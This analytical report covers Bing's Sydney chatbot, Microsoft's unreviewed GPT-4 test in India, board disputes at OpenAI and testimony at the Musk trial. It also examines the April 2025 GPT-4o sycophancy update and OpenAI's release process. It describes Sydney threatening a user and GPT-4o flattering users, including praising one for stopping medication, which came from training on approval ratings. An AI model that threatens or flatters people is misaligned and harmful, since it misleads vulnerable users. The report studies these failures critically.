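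Crampton's version has a good deal to recommend it. No team of testers can match the variety of public use. Mehdi, in *The New Bing and Edge*, counted more than 45 million chats in the first month, and at that scale even very rare faults turn up. The preview did what a staged rollout is supposed to do, since Microsoft learned of the problem and restricted the product before opening it to everyone. It took ten days, which is quick for a large company. (It would have been better still if the small first group had not included people in 169 countries.)

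Scott's version claims much more, and it does not fit the facts. Nobody could have predicted that a columnist would bring up Jung and end up hearing about his marriage. But a tester needed only a free afternoon to talk to Bing for two hours, and a program that plays the user can hold long conversations all night. It was even easier to find the quicker way to make Bing hostile, which was to ask it about articles on its own mistakes. Microsoft was launching a search engine to the press, so reporters were very likely to do that.

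The Bing team also wrote that it had not "fully" envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". Yet the launch announcement had promoted Bing as "more fun" and invited people to ask it for creative work. By then, people had been chatting with ChatGPT for amusement and trying to get around its rules for more than two months. Microsoft also had its own experience with Tay. Mollman's *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) reports that Scott, on a podcast that February, called Tay a catalyzing event, after which the company had to solve such problems to avoid repeating its mistakes.

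On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's own support forum about rude and threatening replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. This warning is harder to discount than Tay's failure. Microsoft could fairly answer that Tay had failed in a different way, and that knowing people will provoke a chatbot does not tell a company how the chatbot will react.

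## The undisclosed GPT-4 test in India

That complaint was the first public trace of a test that Microsoft first denied and then admitted. The story came out in pieces between February 2023 and May 2026, and it contains three facts that people now tend to tell as one. Microsoft's chatbot in India was running at least partly on GPT-4 months before OpenAI announced the model. Microsoft had not put the model through a safety review it had agreed on with OpenAI. And OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not told his board of directors. The evidence for what happened at Microsoft is good, but the evidence for what Altman told the directors is weaker.

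### A complaint that went nowhere

Sydney's replies turned rude after the user, Deepa Gupta, compared it to a robot named Sofia. In the exchange Mollman quotes, she warned that she might report the chatbot, and it answered that nobody would listen to her or believe her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". When she mentioned sharing screenshots, it called her delusional or paranoid. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and beyond her feedback.

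A second user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The customer service representative on the forum seemed not to know what the users were talking about, and asked whether the post was about Bing.

The thread attracted little notice for three months. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted about it on February 20, 2023, and the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wrote about it the next day. Marcus wrote that he had first suspected a hoax. Fortune could not confirm that the chatbot had written those replies, but the date of the thread is good evidence that it had. Gupta posted a week before ChatGPT came out and eleven weeks before the new Bing did, so she could not have been imitating the Sydney stories that were widely reported in February.

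Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange when Fortune asked about it. It repeated Roulston's statement to other reporters about "earlier models" tested in India since late 2020. The version Al-Sibai quoted in *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* dated the start of testing only to "more than a year ago".

The statement gives only the date testing started. Microsoft could have added a new model to the same chatbot at any time in the next two years, and the statement would still be true. Most readers, though, would have concluded that Gupta had been talking to an older model.

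Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, was less careful. He tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reports that he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. The admission is fairly reliable because it is embarrassing, and it is the most useful direct evidence about Microsoft's internal work that the complaint brought out. A user had accurately described the fault on the company's own website. Either the complaint never reached the people who could have acted on it, or they saw it and did not count it. Microsoft said at the time that insights from the Indian tests had informed the new Bing, but it evidently did not draw on this complaint.

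### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to examine powerful new models before they reached people like Gupta. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

The fullest official description of the safety board comes from Microsoft (2023), in a paper on its AI safety policies written for the British government before the AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a collection of AI policy documents, dates the paper to October 26. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment called for them. They had also agreed on "capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model had to go to the board before it was first released or built into a product.

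For each review, teams at the companies documented how they had looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them. This documentation covered adversarial testing and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product.

So the review had to come before the release. Microsoft did not say what happened if the review went badly. Its description includes no thresholds, list of members or voting rule, and does not specify whether either company could go ahead over the other's objection. It also does not specify whether a trial on a small group of users counted as a release, which is the question in the India case.

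Microsoft told the British government that it had used this process for several models, "including GPT-4". Nobody has shown that to be untrue, but the company gave no date for the GPT-4 review. Its account of the Bing Chat launch went from red teaming to the "limited release preview" of February 2023 without mentioning an earlier trial of GPT-4 on the public. An official reading the paper would naturally have assumed that the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 before any ordinary user tried it. By then Microsoft had had almost a year to find out that this was wrong, though the staff who prepared the paper may not have known.

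Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, later described the safety board less favorably. In a video deposition, she said its methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the playing of the deposition for The Verge. Toner was under oath, but she was giving an opinion about quality, not an account of a particular review.

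### An allegation, a denial and a reversal

In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published a letter asking for more freedom to raise concerns about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organizer of the letter and former OpenAI governance researcher, gave the New York Times an example of his concerns. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested in India a version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not have the Deployment Safety Board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

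This was easy to discount at the time because Kokotajlo was passing on what others had said. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and that it rested on what "some employees believed". It also suggested that the lack of detail might be due to agreements that employees had to sign to work at OpenAI, which forbade them to say more.

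Microsoft denied the story. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. This went much further than the company's 2023 statement about "earlier models", which was vague enough to be consistent with almost any later discovery. OpenAI answered in general terms, saying it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

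Microsoft later withdrew the denial, probably in June 2024, when the Times appears to have updated its article, soon after publishing it, with a new statement from Shaw. He acknowledged that Bing had run a small test that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) probably dates the company's confirmation almost two years too late, placing it after the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman on April 7, 2026.

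How badly the denial reflects on Microsoft depends on when the company corrected it. If Microsoft corrected it within days, its press office probably answered before checking. If the denial stood until 2026, Microsoft left a false statement about a safety matter uncorrected while reporters and OpenAI's former directors were contradicting it.

The claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India no longer depends on Kokotajlo. Microsoft first denied the test but later admitted it, and a company has little reason to make up a fact that contradicts its own spokesman. The timing also fits. Microsoft and OpenAI had begun red teaming GPT-4 in late summer 2022, so Microsoft had the model by November.

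However, the admission is narrower than many retellings suggest. If Bing was mixing GPT-4's answers with those of older models, some people in India got answers from GPT-4 and others got answers from an older model. Nobody has established which model called Gupta irrelevant and doomed, and only Microsoft's logs could settle it. The resemblance to what Roose and others saw in February suggests GPT-4, but this is weak evidence because Microsoft had been using the Sydney persona since before GPT-4 existed, and an older model with similar instructions might have produced similarly hostile replies.

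It is also unclear why Shaw got it wrong. He may have known the truth and hidden it, or he may just as well have asked around and repeated the familiar answer about earlier models. The second explanation would be more forgivable, but it would mean that people at Microsoft could not readily say which model their users had been talking to 18 months before, something good change records should show.

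### What Altman told the directors

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company. Its board of directors had a particular reason to care about the test in India, because their job was to make sure that the company served the nonprofit's mission, and they relied heavily on Altman for information.

In March 2025, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published an account, drawn from a forthcoming book, of why OpenAI's directors had briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023. According to the summary in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, Microsoft had released the test in India without the safety board's approval, and the directors never learned of it through official channels. One independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

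Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added detail in the New Yorker in April 2026. Their article drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs Anthropic. They placed the meeting in December 2022 and identified the director as Tasha McCauley, who learned of "the breach" from an employee. They also reported that Microsoft had run the test against OpenAI's advice. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told them the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

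Two careful investigations therefore agree on the main point, but they are not fully independent, because few people attended that meeting and both sets of reporters were bound to talk to some of the same ones. Several of the directors later voted to remove Altman and had an interest in showing that he had kept things from them. No minutes or emails about India have become public.

The reports are strongest on McCauley's side of the story. It is quite believable that she heard about India from an employee, because she would remember such a specific event. It is harder to know what Altman was thinking. If OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there knew of it in advance, but that person need not have been Altman. He could have left it out because he did not know, because he forgot, or because he preferred the directors not to hear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's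 article, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. That is difficult to reconcile with the New Yorker's report that OpenAI had objected to it, and may just be a loose choice of verb.

In a video deposition played to a jury in May 2026, McCauley testified in general terms that the directors lacked confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports another of the directors' grievances from the same case, that Altman had not informed them of the decision to launch ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, one week after Gupta's complaint and shortly before the December meeting. Altman apparently did not tell the directors even about the company's most important product, which makes it easier to believe that he said nothing about the India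 test. It also makes that silence look less like a cover-up of the test in particular.

A second dispute from the same winter is easier to check because it concerns something Altman said, not something he left out. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, he told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. An approval should leave a record that could settle the dispute, but none has been published. Somebody may have informally approved the other two, or Altman may have mistaken a review in progress for a finished one. But if the reporting is accurate, he gave the directors wrong information about whether a check had taken place.

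### Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI, claiming that it had enriched insiders at the expense of its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. His lawyers used the safety reviews as evidence that the company had lost interest in the public good.

On May 7 they called Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its preparations for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at most tasks). According to TechCrunch, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

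Campbell's testimony put the skipped review on record under oath. She was at OpenAI when it happened, though she did not work on Bing and may have learned of it from colleagues. Her testimony matches Kokotajlo's account, both journalistic investigations and Shaw's apparent acknowledgement in 2024. OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined her, but the points reporters noted were about other things. The claim that Microsoft tested the model first and got the review later is about as well supported as it can be without the safety board's own files.

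Much less is known about how the test happened. Search companies constantly try out changes on small groups of users, and an engineer at Bing could have regarded this as one more A/B test. In that case, the rule failed because nobody had made clear that it covered experiments. Cloudflare similarly had a careful process for new software but none for new settings. The New Yorker's report that OpenAI had advised against the test suggests a more deliberate decision. If Microsoft received that advice, at least one person there knew that OpenAI objected. Nobody has publicly identified the person who decided to go ahead.

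Campbell told the jury that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could rely on.

Her assessment of the risk seems fair. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public four months after Gupta's complaint, and the known harm in India is some nasty messages. They would have been worse for someone in real distress, since the chatbot told Gupta that she was alone and that no one would help her. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, arguing that accounts of Sydney's behavior have entered the text that companies use to train later models, so the release may have had permanent effects on AI systems. That is possible, but the famous conversations took place in February 2023, after the official launch, and hardly anyone had read about the ones in India before then.

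Her argument about precedent does not depend on how risky GPT-4 was. The safety board existed to find out whether a model was dangerous before the public used it. If a company skips the review and the model turns out to be harmless, the company was lucky, and its staff have learned that they can skip the review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, made much the same point when he said that "what matters is the process issue". He charged $1,500 an hour, according to Piedmont Exedra, and Musk's lawyers asked him to assume their version of the facts. His evidence therefore bears on how directors ought to react to a skipped review, but not on whether one occurred.

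OpenAI's replies did not directly address the India test. Under cross-examination by the company's lawyers, Campbell agreed that OpenAI probably needed a great deal of money to pursue its goal, and said that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may well be true, and it was a reasonable question in a lawsuit brought by xAI's owner, but it does not answer the complaint. OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a framework for managing their risks. It declined to comment to TechCrunch on its current approach to keeping very advanced AI under control.

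The trial also revealed more about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Hagey had reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board. The company's top lawyer denied saying this. Hagey drew on screenshots, apparently from Murati's Slack messages, that Sutskever had gathered as evidence against Altman.

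Murati confirmed the main point in a video deposition. She testified that after speaking with Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's former general counsel. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's advice, she said no. Her testimony is better evidence than Campbell's on India because she was one of the two people in the conversation. It is still one person's account of a disagreement with a former boss, and Altman may have misunderstood what a lawyer told him.

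The dispute does not by itself show that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review, though Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that it was. Murati's reported answer establishes only that Altman gave her a reason for skipping the review and that she thought the reason was false. Mowshowitz, who is generally harsh on Altman, thought that leaving out the safety board was "not crazy" in this case and objected only to the alleged lie. An updated version of a model that millions of people were already using might reasonably have needed less scrutiny than a new one. But agreed thresholds exist so that nobody has to rely on the chief executive's word about how much review a model needs.

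The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict was on Musk's claims against OpenAI and its leaders, so the jurors did not have to decide who had let GPT-4 reach users in India, or whether Altman had known about it when he met with his directors that December.

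## GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its own testers had said something seemed off. OpenAI had reviewed the update first, whereas Microsoft had tested a model on the public in India without the agreed review. For a few days the chatbot praised almost anything people told it. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) defines as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. OpenAI withdrew the update and, within a week of the launch, published an unusually frank account of how it had made the decision. Much of what is known about the cause still comes from that account.

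### From rollout to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", but the company gave no benchmark scores, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds".

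Complaints reached Altman the same day. A user on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also quotes him saying that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising too much.

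Over the weekend, users posted dozens of screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery. Willison's (2025) favorite came from a Reddit user who had proposed a business selling "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user complained about the flattery, ChatGPT replied that the user showed unusual self-awareness by noticing it.

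Other replies were more worrying. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a user who said he was going to stop taking his medication and was told "I am so proud of you". According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them.

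The examples came from many users in a few days and covered unrelated subjects, though some of these users were testing the chatbot with invented stories, and each screenshot shows only one answer. OpenAI did not dispute the pattern. On April 27, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which was the quickest fix available. On Monday it began restoring the previous model. The rollback took about a day, reaching free users first and paying users later on Tuesday.

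The prompt change briefly misled outsiders about the cause of the flattery. A user known for prompt extraction had captured the system prompt from before and after the change, and Willison compared the two versions. The old one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also posted that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". His post seemed to match the captured prompts, so Willison at first blamed the old sentence. OpenAI later confirmed that the sentence was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Training had put the fault into the model's weights, so new instructions could only limit it until OpenAI restored the old model.

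### OpenAI's explanation of the training

OpenAI wrote in its May 2 postmortem that its engineers usually test many small training adjustments separately, then combine the promising ones into a new model. For this update, the candidates included better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use what it learned about a person in earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

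One of the update's changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

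As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and the model writes two answers.

| | Primary signal | User approval | Total with 20% of the weight on approval | Total with 30% of the weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If *w* is the share of the weight given to user approval, the honest answer's total is 0.70(1 − *w*) + 0.50*w*, or 0.70 − 0.20*w*. The flattering answer's total is 0.60 + 0.20*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.25. Training makes the honest answer more likely below that weight and the flattering one more likely above it. The primary signal still gives the honest answer a higher score, but that score counts for less as *w* rises. Even a lead of 0.02, if consistent, can reshape a model's whole manner, because training repeats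 such comparisons over and over.

The same numbers show how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose two new signals each score the answers as user approval does, and each takes 15% of the weight. The honest answer wins by 0.67 to 0.63 with either signal alone, but the flattering answer wins with both. This is only a loose analogy, because OpenAI did not describe the memory and data changes as reward signals, but it shows why testing each change separately can't replace testing the finished model.

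Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specializes in training models on human feedback, suggests in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI probably trained a second model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and used its predictions as the score. Such a predictor is easy to exploit because the chatbot can learn the simplest ways to raise its score. OpenAI has not confirmed Lambert's account.

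OpenAI hedged its explanation, calling it an "early assessment" and writing that the changes "may have" tipped the balance and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not disclose how it weighted the signals or what the primary signal measured. It also did not describe the obvious experiment of training the same model again without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, noted that OpenAI had still published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

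The explanation also has a gap. Altman had blamed the last *couple* of updates, but OpenAI wrote that the thumbs signal was new in April, so the signal cannot explain any flattery already in the March 27 version. OpenAI evidently restored that version, as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reported.

### Research that bears on the explanation

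Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the April training, but several studies have examined parts of the mechanism.

The claim that a primary reward signal can hold sycophancy in check is plausible. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes an experiment in which a chatbot wrote several comments on a poem that the user claimed to like or dislike, and the researchers kept the comment that a reward model called Starling-RM scored highest. The more comments Starling-RM had to choose from, the less sycophantic the winner was. The researchers had expected the opposite from earlier work. However, Starling-RM is a different reward model from OpenAI's.

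The closest test of adding an approval score to existing ones came from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, which they did for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. At 0.3, the prediction made up about 23% of the combined weight, and helpfulness's share fell from 70% to 54%.

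Each version then answered at least a million prompts from the public. Compared with the version that had no heart score, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts and the strongest 28% more. Over the same range, the average helpfulness score fell by 4% and then by 16%. The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, so the strongest version learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in several replies in a row.

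This supports OpenAI's account fairly well. A modest new weight on approval changed the chatbot's manner, made it somewhat less helpful and made the live trial look like a success. But Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. Hearts also record only enthusiasm, whereas OpenAI's signal included thumbs-down as well. And they applied each score to its own set of prompts, so the scores were not weighed against each other on every answer, as they are in the business-plan example.

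*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a second Meta team, suggests that people don't simply like flattery. It examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In all three, the chosen answer was most often no more or less agreeable than the rejected one. Where people did favor agreement, it was often because the user was right.

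The exceptions matter for ChatGPT, though. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was −2.3 points in a collection that sampled annotators across five countries to study differing values, and 3.4 points in one where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request. This fits a suggestion by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, quoted by Lambert, that sycophancy probably results when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. ChatGPT users do both when they give thumbs ratings. The evidence is indirect because the team analyzed the choices without training a model on them.

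OpenAI had written that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before that user's question. With the profile, all 14 agreed inappropriately more often, by an average of 7 percentage points and by 21 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were written to invite flattery, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. They do suggest that OpenAI should have been more suspicious of memory, especially as the April update also changed when ChatGPT saved memories.

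### The testers who thought it felt off

OpenAI's admissions about its reviews are more damaging than its explanation of the training. The update went through the company's usual reviews. The offline evaluations, including those that tested behavior, "generally looked good", and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, though the company wrote that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and the way models mirror their users, but their work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

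Tests for sycophancy were easy to find. Georgetown Law points to two public sets, the older of them from Anthropic. In one simple test, a chatbot called Starling-LM gave more positive feedback on a poem 70% of the time when the user claimed to like it, but only 7% of the time when the user claimed to dislike it. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the company's plain admission that it had run no such evaluation and hoped that it would now test every goal in the Model Spec.

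The tests that could stop a release also did not cover this fault. OpenAI said its launch-blocking safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by a malicious user. The company also checked answers about suicide and health, but it used its tests of misbehavior such as deception mainly to track progress. The people ChatGPT encouraged in April were telling it their plans without malicious intent.

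The warning came from hands-on testing, in which some of the experts reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy at this stage, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says the company had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style, which goes beyond what OpenAI wrote. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the testers had discussed sycophancy by name before the launch.

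OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model, citing the positive signals from users in the trial, and later called the decision "the wrong call" in its postmortem. It did not say who made the decision, how many testers had objected or whether any had asked for a delay.

Lambert has some sympathy for the people who decided to release the update. A release like this comes with perhaps hundreds of measurements, and it is hard to weigh a vague unease against them. Models often feel odd to testers, who can talk themselves into or out of a suspicion. Researchers also build their careers on improving measurable scores, so they naturally trust scores over hunches.

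Mowshowitz is much less forgiving. He would give the testers a collective veto, so anyone who wanted to launch despite their objections would have to persuade them first. Some hunches are wrong, so a veto would delay some good updates too. But OpenAI would have needed only a few days to find out what the testers meant, and there is no evidence that the April update was urgent.

Lambert reports that some well-respected people in AI suspected OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and backed down only when users objected. He thinks the flattery resulted from an error in training and evaluation, and that the people who shape model behavior at the leading companies are not trying to hook users. He bases this on conversations with those people, who would be likely to see it that way. The known facts support a view between these two. OpenAI deliberately trained the model to win approval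 and launched it because it had done so, but there is no good evidence that anyone there wanted the flattery that came with it.

### Why the A/B test could not catch it

An A/B test is usually the strongest evidence a company has before launch, since it involves real users and a fair comparison. It could hardly have helped here, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it in the test partly by the same ratings. If flattery raises those ratings, it also improves the test result.

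In the business-plan example, the trial would record only the approval scores, 0.50 for the old version's honest answer and 0.80 for the new version's flattery. The new version would win easily, and more flattery would widen its lead. The comparison would leave out the primary signal's scores of 0.70 and 0.60. Adding users would not help, because a larger trial would reduce random error and make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

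Timing makes the problem worse because people rate an answer when they read it, while bad advice causes harm later. The man who announced that he was giving up his medication might well have clicked thumbs-up on the reply. Each participant in a trial also sees only their own conversations. Someone may be pleased that ChatGPT complimented their business plan until they learn from Reddit that it had also highly praised "shit on a stick" as a business idea.

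Public scores based on preference have the same weakness. LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. Willison noted at the time that the March version of GPT-4o had gone straight to second place on its leaderboard. Altman's Sunday post seems to have covered that version too.

The trial may have correctly measured how much users liked the new version. The loudest complaints came from people who post about AI on X and Reddit, and OpenAI published no ratings from the weekend after launch, so most users may have kept liking it. The launch would still have been a mistake because, as OpenAI itself said, the company is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly, and this feedback could not show whether the answers were good for users. To learn that from a trial, OpenAI would have needed a separate measure, such as having reviewers read a sample of the conversations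 and mark each case of undeserved agreement.

### Two statements in four days

OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. It attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The statement did not mention the A/B test, the missing evaluation, the testers or the decision to overrule them. A reader would have concluded that the problem was a training mistake nobody had noticed.

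Willison called the statement "relatively thin". Soon afterwards, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, OpenAI's head of model behavior, Joanne Jang, conceded that "we didn't bake in enough nuance" and said the company was building new ways to measure sycophancy. Her answer hinted that the existing ones were inadequate, but OpenAI did not disclose until its May 2 postmortem that the release process had included no test for sycophancy.

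OpenAI also described the thumbs ratings differently in the two documents. In the first, it listed them among the signals it uses to shape model behavior, as if this were routine. In the second, it wrote that the update had "introduced" a reward signal based on them. Both may be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as choosing training examples. But OpenAI disclosed only in the second that it had just tried something new. This surprised Willison, since the company had been collecting the ratings for years. The former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, quoted by Mowshowitz, called any use of thumbs-up data in training risky.

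Public pressure clearly got the update withdrawn, because OpenAI had already released it to everyone based on its own tests. Its effect on OpenAI's second statement is harder to judge. Critics had complained about the first statement, and several journalists had contacted Willison about the story. But Altman had promised on Sunday to share what the company learned, and said on Tuesday that more details would follow in the coming days, so OpenAI probably planned a longer account anyway.

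OpenAI itself disclosed that some employees had sensed a problem before the launch. The fact was embarrassing, and users could not have learned it from ChatGPT's flattering replies, which would have been the same if no tester had questioned the model. The claims that the evaluations looked good and that trial users were happy also rest on OpenAI's word, but they help to excuse the launch, and the company released no scores.

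### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to adjust its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add guardrails for honesty, let more users test models before release, and expand its evaluations. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several default personalities.

The second statement was more specific about how the company would approve a release:

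- OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems could all block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the deployment process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a new version in an "alpha" phase before launch.
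- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and would check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.
- Safety work would pay more attention to people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Outsiders can check whether release notes list known limitations and whether an alpha phase happened, since the volunteers will know that they took part. The most important promise, to block launches for bad behavior, is the hardest to verify because a blocked launch may never become public. OpenAI also did not specify who would have the authority to block a launch, or what would happen the next time testers' judgments conflicted with the numbers.

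Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI never promised in its postmortem to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, even though it had identified them as a likely contributor to the flattery.

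## What reporters and lawsuits later found about ChatGPT's testing

In its postmortem of May 2025, OpenAI did not name the person who approved the flattering update or say how many testers had objected. Reporters learned more by interviewing employees, and since August 2025 bereaved families and state governments have been trying to obtain OpenAI's records through the courts. The lawsuits have so far revealed less than one might expect from so many cases, because much of what they allege about testing comes from the press.

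### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had fit an important set of safety evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The company's leaders had already set the launch date. Three people told the newspaper about this anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process."

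A representative of the preparedness team, the OpenAI group responsible for these tests, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. He said that the timing was "squeezed" but insisted that a week had been enough. He had seen the problem coming in April and had agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held "dry runs" in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

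The two sides agree about the week of testing but disagree about whether it was adequate. The fallback plan is a good answer to the charge that the tests were only for show, since a bad result could have changed which model the public got. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about haste, because the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyze them.

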